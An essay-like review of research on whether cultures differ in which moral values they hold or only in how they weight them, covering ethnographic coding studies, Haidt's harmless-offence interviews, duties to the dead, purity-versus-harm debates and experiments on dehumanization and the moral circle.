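Schwartz holds that any value word in any language belongs somewhere on the circle. Another team found some support for this in ratings from an Estonian questionnaire developed independently of his theory. However, a map of correlations gives every word a position, whatever the word means. Suppose that the people who care most about keeping dead relatives content also tend to be traditional. The word for that duty will appear near "tradition", and a researcher may see only a familiar kind of value, although other societies have no such concern.

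Value lists also tend to contain only things that most people want. In *What is the “Opposite” of a Value?*, Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022) studied words for goals that most people find undesirable, which fell into three groups: elitism, rebellion and disrepute. On maps of the ratings, universalism lay opposite elitism and tradition lay opposite rebellion, whereas Schwartz's circle places values opposite other values. Most people presumably give these undesirable goals a negative weight or none, but if someone seeks disrepute for its own sake, a list of desirable words would omit that concern.

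### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

All these dictionary studies used European languages. Much of the written evidence about societies that psychologists have seldom surveyed comes from ethnographies, the descriptions that anthropologists and other visitors wrote after living there. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used ethnographies in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test morality as cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together.

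The theory draws on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Suppose two farmers want the same field. A fight could injure both, so both do better if they can settle the matter another way. One can show strength and the other can give way, they can divide the field, or they can leave it with whoever had it first. The theory traces bravery and respect for superiors to contests of strength, fairness to division, and property rights to prior possession. Three more values come from other problems: helping relatives, working with one's group, and trading favours. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good.

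To test this, the researchers used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies in which specialists have indexed each paragraph by topic. They chose 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. Using index headings and keyword searches, they found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Curry and Mullins coded every paragraph, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The three then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

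They ended with 962 observations in which a source presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and 961 of these presented it as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk supported respect for property.

This is strong evidence that few societies condemn cooperation as such, but weaker evidence that every society cares about all seven kinds. If a community gave no weight to property, an ethnographer might never mention the subject, and the coders would record nothing rather than a negative judgment. Curry and colleagues reported finding no case of explicit indifference, but they had not coded for it.

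The coders found property in 90% of societies, the highest share of the seven values, and fairness in 15%, the lowest. They found an average of 4.4 values per society, but only one each for the Somali and the Khasi. Coders found more values in societies with more paragraphs of text, a correlation of 0.43, so some gaps reflect thin records and can't be read as omissions. The number of paragraphs accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though, so there may be other causes.

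Another cause is how the researchers defined the categories. They counted fairness only when people divided a resource to settle or prevent a dispute. The third coder at first included sharing in general and marked 170 paragraphs, but the final count was 17. Under the broader definition, fairness might have looked like one of the most common values in the sample.

### Counting words in 256 societies

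Reading paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) automated the work in *Moral universals*. They and five colleagues listed words and phrases for acting on or violating each of the seven values, then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. They had to remove some of the additions, such as synonyms for "penis", which is one sense of "member" in WordNet.

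A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list. It covered 9,653 paragraphs that the archive files under ethics, from the original 60 societies and 196 others. Another 75 societies in the archive had no such paragraphs. The researchers used the earlier hand coding to estimate which percentages indicated that a value was present. The table gives the percentage of societies with each value.

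| Value | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Bravery (the word lists add generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |

The word count produced many false positives. For family values, it flagged 579 paragraphs from the original 60 societies, but the hand coders had found the value in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argued that the program probably overestimates by about the same amount in the other 196 societies, because the percentages of moral words hardly differ between the two sets of paragraphs. They concluded that the true figures are also about the same. That is plausible, but the share of societies in which the program found each value was 7 to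 19 percentage points lower among the 196. Hand coding a sample of those societies would be a better test.

Counting words cannot distinguish praise from blame, or a value from its denial. Checking passages that the program had highlighted, the researchers found one about the !Kung San of southern Africa, who "attach no value to fighting" and whose heroes are healers. In a passage about the Mapuche of South America, physical bravery is the chief virtue. The researchers suggested that their apparent counterexamples reflect competition between values. That explanation fits the Bedouin, who are proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, better than it fits the !Kung. If the ethnographer was right, the !Kung nearly omit a concern that the Mapuche put first, although the !Kung may well value courage in the face of illness or hunger.

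### Outside the seven categories

Curry and colleagues coded their sources for only seven values, so the coding could not identify others. They noted that the sources also discussed hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality, some forms of purity, and the behaviour that gods, spirits and ancestors expect, but they did not code any of these.

In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also care about what happens to corpses and about sexual acts that have little to do with being a good cooperative partner. The philosopher David Wong added that Confucians admire a ritual partly for how gracefully it is performed. Curry and colleagues replied that societies moralize disgust when it helps solve a cooperative problem, such as disposing of bodies that could spread disease, and that much of sexual morality may have a similar origin.

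Even if this is correct, it explains why a concern arose rather than what people now value. A family that washes its dead may be following a custom that once prevented infection. If the family would still wash them after a doctor ruled out any risk, it values the washing, or the dignity of the dead, for its own sake. An AI system that valued only cooperation would have no reason to continue the custom.

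The ethnographers' own vocabulary also shapes the results. In the hand coding, the phrase "property rights" alone counted as moral approval, even if the local language had no equivalent. The archive's instructions for the heading "Ethics" list honesty, loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples, so a passage about feeding ancestors might well be filed under another heading. Other databases have similar problems. *Gods are watching and so what?* criticizes older coding schemes that count a god as punishing wrongdoing only if it is also a creator, which would exclude a local spirit who punishes thieves.

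Two observers can also describe the same people differently. One ethnographer wrote that among the Navajo every debt must be repaid. Another wrote that the Navajo consider help free, and quoted a man who said, "Thanks, you can do it again some day."

A people's own stories show more directly what they choose to talk about. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust and concern for people in general were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Still, storytellers have little reason to mention values that their audience takes for granted.

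### Unspoken concerns and missing weights

An ethnographer has no reason to record that villagers would rather have real children than imaginary ones. A dictionary study might collect the word "real", but factor analysis would probably remove it, like statement 7 in the invented survey. Other concerns may go unnamed because people act on them without thinking and notice them only when something goes wrong.

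Word frequency also does not measure how much a concern matters to people. In the archive, words from the family lists make up 0.92% of the text and words from the fairness lists 0.04%, but this does not mean that family matters 23 times as much. Alfano and colleagues warned against such comparisons because the lists differ in length and some of their words are common in any text. Comparing how often two societies mention the same value is safer, but a society may mention theft often because theft is common there.

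We can learn more about the weights of values from conflicts between them. The hand coders could not measure how strongly a society held each value, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Wong gave an example from within Confucianism. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men cared about family and justice but ranked them differently. The texts are not enough to establish how far their weights differed, or whether Confucius would have protected a father who had committed a worse crime, such as murder.

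## Field studies of divinity, purity and duties to ancestors

Curry and colleagues did not code purity, sexual conduct or the demands of ancestors, although their sources discussed all of them. These topics are promising places to look for a concern that some people hold and others lack. Fieldworkers can also ask people whether an act would still be wrong if it hurt nobody, which readers of old ethnographies cannot do.

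### Chicken after a funeral

For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed adults and children in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. In Bhubaneswar they spoke to families from the priestly Brahman caste and to "Untouchable" families.

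The researchers asked about 39 acts. Some would look bad in either Bhubaneswar or Chicago, such as ignoring an accident victim. Others, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death, broke rules that mattered mainly in Bhubaneswar. Brahmans and Chicagoans both condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmans condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father died. The Indian participants treated such rules as binding on people everywhere, and judged many breaches of them more serious than the acts that American psychologists class as moral wrongs.

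Shweder later sorted the reasons people give for moral judgments into three kinds of ethics:

- In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and what matters is harm, rights and justice.
- In the ethics of community, a person holds a role in a family, caste or nation, and owes others duty, respect and obedience.
- In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure and avoid pollution. An act can degrade someone in this sense without harming anyone else.

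Shweder held that cultures rely on the three ethics to different degrees, which would be reweighting. But he also argued that the modern West has restricted morality to the ethics of autonomy, which sounds more like omission.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues offered a simpler explanation. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would therefore act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Chicagoans also think it wrong to insult a spouse, but they do not believe that fish has this effect. Similarly, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) notes that people in Bhubaneswar believed a son who ate the chicken would stop his father's soul from reaching the afterlife. If Turiel was right, the two communities shared a concern about harm and disagreed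 about what causes it.

### Harmless offences in Brazil and the United States

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to get around this objection. They wrote five stories in which nobody gets hurt, then checked whether their participants agreed that nobody did:

- A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
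- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but is too busy to do it.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss each other passionately in secret.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

The researchers interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city, half the participants were richer and half were poorer, and all the richer adults were university students. Interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also asked about two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do. Anyone who said that either custom was bad was treating the rule as universal.

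The table gives the adults' answers in percentages. The first two columns cover only cases in which the participant had said that the act hurt nobody but would be unpleasant to see. The last two columns show how often participants explained their judgments of the stories in terms of autonomy (including any mention of harm) or divinity.

| Adults | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere | Autonomy | Divinity |
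|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 65 | 76 | 15 | 7 |
| Recife, richer | 47 | 33 | 37 | 12 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 60 | 79 | 23 | 14 |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 41 | 28 | 39 | 14 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 78 | 60 | 16 | 16 |
| Philadelphia, richer | 16 | 10 | 59 | 9 |

Most of the poorer adults condemned acts that they had just called harmless, so a belief in hidden harm does not easily explain their answers. Class made more difference than country, and students in Philadelphia answered more like Brazilian students than like their poorer neighbours. In the groups that condemned most, discomfort predicted whether participants would call an act universally wrong better than perceived harm did. Answers about discomfort matched that judgment in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for answers about harm. Among the more permissive groups, harm was the better predictor.

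This is good evidence that many people's morality extends beyond what they themselves describe as harm, but weaker evidence for a separate concern with purity. People rarely cited divinity except when explaining their judgments of the chicken story. The poorer adults in Recife, who were among the most likely to condemn the stories, cited it least. They talked more about respect and duty, or restated the rule. The groups had only 30 members each and differed in race, religion and how the researchers recruited them, so the study cannot establish which of these differences mattered.

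The results also do not show that the Philadelphia students lacked the concern. The two main questions measured whether people would enforce a rule and apply it abroad, but a person can value something without wanting to impose it on anyone. The students said that 65% of the stories would bother them to watch and that 40% were at least a little wrong. Some of this may have been squeamishness, since people can hate the sight of surgery without thinking it makes the world worse. Still, a student who would never cut up a flag, but thinks others should be allowed to, probably places some value on the flag.

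### What the living owe the dead

The most common reason people gave for condemning the son in the grave story was that he broke his promise. In many societies, people owe things to the dead without having promised anything.

In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, children owe their parents service in life, a proper burial, and sacrifices after death. Mourning for a parent lasts into the third year, and the mourner gives up fine food, music and comfortable clothes. When a student, Zai Wo, suggests one year is enough, Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. Zai Wo says he would. After he leaves, Confucius says that Zai Wo lacks humanity, and points out that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. On this account, children owe the duty in return for the care their parents gave them.

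The duty to sacrifice to ancestors doesn't clearly depend on whether the dead notice. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote that the common people see sacrifice as serving ghosts, while the gentleman sees it as part of the human way of life. Mozi, an earlier critic of the Confucians, rejected this sort of view, saying that denying ghosts while studying sacrifices was like learning how to receive guests when there are no guests.

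The Merina of highland Madagascar owe their ancestors fresh cloth and a place in the family tomb. In a ceremony called *famadihana*, relatives open the tomb, take out the bodies, wrap them in new silk shrouds, dance with them and put them back. They may also bring home the remains of a relative who died far away. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch, whose *Placing the Dead* (1971) is a standard account, emphasized how much it matters to the Merina to be buried among their kin on ancestral land.

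People who hold the ceremony say that ancestors appear in dreams and complain of the cold, that they can bless their descendants with health and children, and that they may send illness if the living neglect them. Families also talk about love and respect for the dead, and many Christians take part. A family that wraps its dead only to avoid illness is treating the ceremony as a means to health, while one that does it out of love for its grandparents is closer to the Confucian mourner.

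### Qeirat

In *Foundations of morality in Iran* (2020), Atari, Graham and Dehghani found that the original five moral foundations did not cover everything that mattered to Iranians. Their qualitative studies pointed to *qeirat*, a protective sense of honour that leads people to guard their female relatives, romantic partners, wider family and country. They proposed it as an additional foundation.

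Much of this is familiar elsewhere, since people in most places want to protect their families and many want to defend their country. English has no exact equivalent for the word, but English speakers may still have the concern. The word may combine loyalty, jealousy and family pride, which English speakers have separately. The idea most likely to be missing elsewhere is that a man should guard his sister's honour even when she is safe and does not want him to. Many people who love their sisters would give that idea no weight.

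### Telling an absent concern from a light one

Each of these cases has at least three possible readings. Outsiders may lack the concern, they may have it but give it little weight, or both groups may share a familiar concern, such as avoiding harm, but disagree about the facts. Shweder saw the need to separate values from beliefs. In *Items & Issues* (2000), he recommended following sensible economists in analysing behaviour as the joint product of what people want and the constraints they face, including their beliefs about causes.

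Comparing two options that differ on only one concern may help tell the readings apart. In the weighted sum, the difference in value between two options is the sum of each weight multiplied by the difference in that concern's score. If only one concern's score differs, every other term is zero, so even a tiny positive weight decides the choice.

Suppose a hiker who doesn't believe in an afterlife passes a fallen headstone in an abandoned cemetery. The dead person has no living relatives, and nobody is watching. If the hiker would spend two minutes setting the stone upright but not twenty, she gives respect for the dead a small positive weight. If she wouldn't make even the slightest effort, she may give it none. Because even the slightest effort is still some effort, the test can't prove that the weight is exactly zero, only that it is too small to matter in almost any real decision.

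The second part of the test is to ask people who follow the custom what they would do if they became convinced that the dead could not be hurt, could not help and would never know. Each of the three readings predicts a different pair of answers.

| Reading | Follower who no longer believes the dead can be affected | Outsider who could follow the custom at almost no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lack the concern | Continues | Does not bother |
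| Outsiders weight it lightly | Continues | Follows it |
| Same concern, different belief | Stops | Does not bother |

If the disagreement is really about facts, an outsider who came to believe that the dead suffer from neglect should begin to follow the custom. That alone would not show that the disagreement was about facts, because anyone who cares about suffering would have a reason to begin whether or not it was.

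Xunzi closely resembles the follower in the table. He defended the rites without thinking that they depended on ghosts, so a mistaken belief about the dead cannot fully explain Confucian mourning. Outsiders who put flowers on a parent's grave without expecting the parent to notice seem to share some of the concern. Most people elsewhere probably give it less weight, though few would consider three years of plain food a good way to express it.

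For the Merina, belief seems to matter more, but it is hard to say exactly what people believe. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (2008), Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked Vezo villagers, from the island's west coast, which processes continue after death. Some heard a story about a corpse, others one about the rituals for an ancestor. Participants generally said that death ends most bodily and mental functions, but those who heard the ritual story were more likely to say that some mental processes continue. If people's beliefs about the dead vary with the setting, an interviewer who asks them to suppose that the ancestors feel nothing may get different answers at a clinic than at a tomb.

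The evidence from Bhubaneswar is still ambiguous. The Brahmans explained their judgments by saying that the soul was polluted and the body defiled, which could mean that they thought pollution was bad in itself or that they feared what it would do to someone. It would have been better to ask them whether the son could eat chicken if his father's soul had already arrived safely. The equivalent question for qeirat is whether a brother has failed if his sister is safe, happy and certain never to be gossiped about.

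The harmless stories come closest to the first half of the test. Many participants still condemned an act after saying that it hurt nobody, which counts against the third reading. But nobody carried out the second half, for example by asking the Philadelphia students whether they would rather use an old towel than a flag if both were equally handy.

Comparisons within countries make it less likely that whole nations lack the ethics of divinity. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States. In both countries, orthodox participants reasoned more in terms of divinity, and progressive participants more in terms of autonomy. So both Americans and Indians can reason about sanctity and individual rights. These averages fit reweighting well, although some individuals could still lack one of the concerns entirely.

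### Is impurity a kind of harm?

Schein and Gray (2017) give the third reading its most ambitious defence in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. They argue that people judge an act immoral when they see someone intentionally causing damage to a vulnerable victim. On their account, harm depends on perception, so a participant may see harm in an act that a psychologist designed to be harmless. Schein and Gray accept that there are many different values but deny that anyone intuitively condemns an act in which they see no harm.

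Gray and colleagues reviewed 158 articles on moral purity published between 1990 and 2019 and found nine different meanings, including avoiding germs, chastity, self-control, respect for God and keeping to the natural order. The average definition combined between three and four of them. The main thing the meanings had in common was that they did not involve obvious harm to another person. Gray and colleagues therefore doubted that purity is a single thing, which fits the weak purity items in the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

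They also cited evidence that people see victims in supposedly victimless acts. After reading about someone rubbing faeces on a Bible, participants rated a child as suffering more. Participants' ratings of harm and impurity for a set of moral violations correlated at 0.89. The acts that researchers had designed to be harmful even scored higher on impurity than those designed to be impure.

If this is right, cultures may differ mainly in what they believe to be vulnerable. Gray and colleagues considered whether only some groups moralize purity, or whether everyone understands defilement but applies it to different things. They favoured the second account, at least for American politics, where conservatives may see defilement in sex outside marriage and liberals in a polluted river. In terms of the weighted sum, the two sides would share a concern but score it by different rules, as with the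 aliens who found a new shade of pixel exciting.

Defenders of purity as a separate concern point to the participants who condemned the act even though they denied that anyone was hurt. Gray and colleagues can reply that people may sense harm without reporting it. But people may also condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards, so the harm they report may have had nothing to do with their judgment. Haidt and colleagues described a child who condemned the woman with the flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. They also cited experiments in which people refused to drink juice that had contained a cockroach, even after the experimenters told them the insect was sterile.

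The correlation of 0.89 cannot show whether harm makes acts seem impure or impurity makes them seem harmful. It would also be high if participants used both words to mean "very bad", as Gray and colleagues suspect they sometimes do with "impure". Nor does it prove that the two concerns are the same, since concerns that always rise and fall together across people can still be distinct.

Disgust once seemed to offer a way to separate concerns about purity from concerns about harm. If disgust drove a distinct purity mechanism, making people feel disgusted should make them condemn impure acts more harshly. A meta-analysis that Gray and colleagues cite found that inducing disgust had only a tiny effect on moral judgments in general, 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. This weakens the case for a special link between purity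 and disgust, but it does not show that concerns about purity are really concerns about harm, because people could value purity without feeling sick when someone violates it.

Other evidence for a distinction comes from earlier research, cited by Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in which people found it harder to imagine circumstances that would lessen the wrongness of an impure act than of a harmful one. It is easy to think of a good reason for pushing somebody, such as getting them out of the path of a car, but harder to think of one for having sex with a chicken. Gray and colleagues answer that such acts are also much stranger than ordinary harms, and that differences in how people judge the two disappear when researchers match them for strangeness and severity. Some defenders of the distinction decline to match them because they consider strangeness part of what makes an act impure.

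Recent papers have not resolved the dispute. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* supports the harm-based view, but acknowledges research in which perceived harm is more a result of condemnation than a cause of it. The review of earlier work in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* finds mixed support for the five moral foundations, but accepts that some kinds of moral norm, such as those about harm, fairness and loyalty, really do differ.

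A more basic objection, made in an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, is that if the theory counts impurity as harm to the soul and disrespect as harm to authority, it redescribes the differences between people without explaining them. It leaves open why conservatives see more harm than liberals do when a person burns a flag in private.

Moral disagreements sometimes come from different factual beliefs. A Brahman and a Chicagoan may disagree about whether a father has a soul that eating chicken can obstruct, and if they agreed about that, they might agree about whether it is wrong to eat the chicken. But a few participants in the study by Haidt and colleagues said that the flag itself was harmed. Presumably they did not think that cloth feels pain, so no fact about flags would have settled their disagreement with the students, which was over whether anyone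 can wrong a flag. Even if every judgment of impurity were a perception of harm, some of those perceptions would express a difference in values.

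## Experiments on dehumanization and the limits of moral concern

People disagree about what can be a victim, such as whether anyone can wrong a flag. They also exclude other people from moral concern. Slaveholders and perpetrators of genocide have often cared a great deal about their own families, so they seem to have had some concern for other people's welfare. The weighted sum cannot yet describe them, because it has a single weight for other people's welfare and does not specify which people.

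### Two kinds of zero

To fix this, the score on a concern can itself be a sum over all the beings the concern might cover:

v(x) = a1·u1(x) + a2·u2(x) + … + am·um(x)

Each u is how well one being fares in outcome x. Each a is an inclusion weight, which sets how much that being counts. Each being therefore contributes w × a × u to the total, where w is the weight on the concern itself.

Suppose local men work in one shaft of a mine and migrants work in another. Ventilating a shaft would raise its miners' welfare by 0.5 and reduce other things the owner values by 0.2. One owner gives the miners' welfare a weight of 0.6 and everyone an inclusion weight of 1. He values the welfare gain in each shaft at 0.3, which exceeds the loss of 0.2, so he ventilates both. A second owner also gives welfare a weight of 0.6, but his inclusion weight for migrants is 0, so he ventilates only the locals' shaft.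 A third gives no weight to anyone else's welfare and ventilates neither.

The migrants breathe the same dust under the second and third owners, though only the third omits a concern. The difference may still matter to them eventually, because the second owner's concern would cover the migrants if he came to count them, while the third has no such concern to extend. To tell the two owners apart, an observer has to look at the locals' shaft as well as the migrants', because an owner's treatment of the migrants depends on the product of the two weights.

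Inclusion weights can vary between concerns. Many people, for example, care about a pig's pain but not its privacy. A mistaken belief can also look like a weight of zero, as when an owner thinks migrants' lungs are immune to dust.

An inclusion weight can also be negative. An owner who gives the migrants a weight of −1 gains 0.3 when their welfare falls by 0.5, so he would pay to pump dust into their shaft. The owner who merely excludes them would spend nothing to hurt them. Much of the dispute about dehumanization is over which of these owners the perpetrators of atrocities resemble.

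### Measuring the moral circle

The philosopher Peter Singer described a moral circle, a boundary between the beings whose interests people consider and those they ignore. According to *Moral expansiveness short form*, early psychological studies treated everything as either inside or outside the circle. In 2016, Crimston and colleagues introduced degrees of inclusion with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place 30 entities, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, in one of four zones. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* lists the scores as 3 points for the inner circle, 2 for the outer circle, 1 for the fringes and 0 for outside the boundary. Totals run from 0 to 90.

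These points are rough inclusion weights, including an explicit zero. Adults tend to put family and friends at the centre and animals and the environment near the edge. According to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, they place villains outside the boundary and grant them no moral recognition. So ordinary people report inclusion weights of zero for some people, although it is unclear how many would act accordingly. Someone who puts a murderer outside the boundary might still object if a guard let him die of thirst.

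The total score does not show which entities are inside a person's moral circle. A person who gives 15 human targets 3 points each and everything else nothing scores 45, as does a person who gives half the entities 2 points each and the other half 1.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* describes a task that directly records how people distribute moral concern. Participants divide 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, from their immediate family to all things in existence, including rocks. Because the total is fixed, giving more to one circle means giving less to another, so a zero for amphibians may mean only that the participant ran out of units. Outside the task, a person can come to care more about amphibians without caring less about family.

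### Emotions, minds and silhouettes

Around 2000, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues proposed that people routinely see some groups as slightly less human, which they called infrahumanization. *The Role of Valence and Uniqueness of Emotions* explains that they distinguished primary emotions, such as fear and joy, which people think animals share, from secondary emotions, such as hope and resentment, which people think only humans have. Participants attributed more secondary emotions to their own group than to another, whether the emotions were pleasant or unpleasant, but showed no such bias for primary emotions. *The Influence of Mimicry on the Reduction of Infra-Humanization* notes that infrahumanization occurred even between students from mainland Spain and the Canary Islands, who had no conflict of interest.

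The psychologist Harriet Over objected in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020) that the unpleasant emotions often reflect well on the people who feel them. Guilt, for example, is painful, but people who feel it tend to make amends. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* describes experiments that controlled for this. Participants attributed kind emotions more to their own group and hostile emotions more to the other group, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human. Some of the evidence for infrahumanization may therefore show only that people think their own group is nicer than others. Even someone who believes that Canary Islanders feel less nostalgia may care just as much when one of them breaks a leg.

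In 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of ten people as they viewed 48 photographs of people from different social groups. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region that is usually active when people think about other minds, responded to every kind of group except those that Americans stereotype as both hostile and incompetent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. For those groups, activity rose instead in the insula and amygdala, a pattern that *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* calls consistent with disgust. Ten people is a small sample, and weak activity in one region does not establish that the viewers thought homeless people had no minds, let alone that their pain did not matter.

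In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) showed participants a row of five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and explained that some people "seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals". Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how evolved they considered the average member of each of 13 groups. In the first analysis, 172 Americans rated Arabs 10.6 points and Muslims 14.0 points below Americans. Another 96 people who were not given the explanation gave almost the same ratings.

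The table gives the average gap between participants' ratings of their own group and of the target group in later samples.

| Participants | Target group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, two months before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings | Arabs | 10.8 |
| Americans, 11 to 16 days after the bombings | Arabs | 15.6 |
| Americans, about six months after | Arabs | 10.1 |
| 128 non-Muslim Britons, days after two Muslim converts murdered a soldier | Muslims | 21.0 |
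| 906 Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 |

The rise after the bombings came more from higher ratings of Americans than from lower ratings of Arabs. Still, Americans who rated Arabs further below Americans were much more likely to agree with a message calling for every Muslim to be wiped off the planet, even after controlling for how threatening they found Arabs. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 fighting in Gaza and found that each side dehumanized the other to an extreme and similar degree.

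The slider does not measure inclusion weights directly, and people give low ratings for different reasons. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, some participants said they had given illegal immigrants low ratings because they misunderstood the picture or made a mistake. Others accepted that the immigrants were human but thought they deserved to suffer. *Salience Matters* found that ratings also depend on which other groups are on the list.

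The ratings seem to measure more than dislike. In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues scanned people's brains while they rated groups on this scale and while they rated how much they disliked the same groups, and found different responses for the two ratings.

### A broken thumb

If dehumanization works by making victims seem less able to think and feel, its effect should depend on why somebody wants to hurt them. In the formula, a person who doubts that a victim can suffer expects u to change less. This removes a reason to hold back if the inclusion weight is positive, but weakens the motive for hurting the victim if the weight is negative.

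In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested a similar idea in five experiments with American online participants. They contrasted instrumental violence, where the attacker wants something else and the victim is in the way, with moral violence, where the attacker thinks the victim deserves to be hurt.

In the first experiment, 187 people judged either sweatshop labour and animal testing or the killing of murderers and enemy soldiers. They also rated how well the victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate. Participants who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them, a correlation of −0.39. For murderers and soldiers the correlation was −0.01. The second experiment found the same contrast for a single practice, drone strikes. Participants who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians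 approved more of strikes that killed civilians (−0.34), but the humanity they saw in terrorists was not significantly correlated with their approval of strikes that killed terrorists.

These correlations do not show what causes what, since people who buy cheap shirts may play down the workers' feelings afterwards. The third experiment therefore varied the description of the victim. The researchers asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a man's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some participants read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was imaginative, ambitious, high-strung and insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break the thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to break it as punishment hardly differed, averaging 4.04 for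 the anonymous man and 4.13 for John.

The results of this experiment are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The description had a significant effect for money but not for punishment, and the difference between those two effects was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" is at most a mild form of dehumanization. Participants may simply have found it harder to hurt a person they knew something about.

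The last two experiments reversed the question and found clearer differences. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated him as less human than people who imagined no harm, 3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale. In the final experiment the stranger was asleep, which makes people see him as having less of a mind. Those who imagined pricking him as punishment for being evil rated him as more human, 3.60 against 2.98, possibly because they needed him to understand what was happening.

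However, someone can want a bad man to suffer without giving his welfare a negative inclusion weight. A judge may give a convict's welfare positive weight but still send him to prison because justice counts for more. One way to separate the two motives is to offer a painless punishment that achieves everything else the punisher wants, including deterrence and public blame. The judge would accept it, but someone with a negative inclusion weight would not. People who believe that justice itself requires the guilty to feel pain would also refuse, so the test would have to include an innocent victim. Rai and colleagues did not try to separate these motives.

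### Rats cannot be traitors

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) draws on the philosopher Kate Manne and others to set out a more basic objection to the idea that dehumanization explains atrocities. Nazi propagandists called Jews rats and lice, but often in the same texts they also called them swindlers, traitors and murderers, accusations that make sense only against people. People who kill rats also don't humiliate them first or force them to watch other rats die. Perpetrators who do such things to human beings seem to know very well that their victims can feel shame and grief.

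On this view, seeing someone as human protects them much less than people hope. Manne discussed Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He was enraged because he thought women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him. Conversely, people take devoted care of babies and pets, which lack many typically human abilities, and Over adds that Hitler adored his dogs.

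Dehumanization researchers replied that Over had exaggerated their claims. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's target a straw man and maintained that people see others as less human to varying degrees, without believing they are literally animals. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, argued that a person can seem human in one respect but not another. For example, a perpetrator might think of his victims as cunning but incapable of mercy. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who defines dehumanization as regarding others as subhuman creatures, has come to think that perpetrators see their victims as both human and subhuman at once, and find them horrifying because of it.

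Giner-Sorolla and colleagues did accept part of the objection. Many theories had assumed, without testing it, that recognizing a humanlike mind is enough to make people care. It might not be enough, because in the formula a perpetrator can have an accurate view of u and still multiply it by zero or a negative number.

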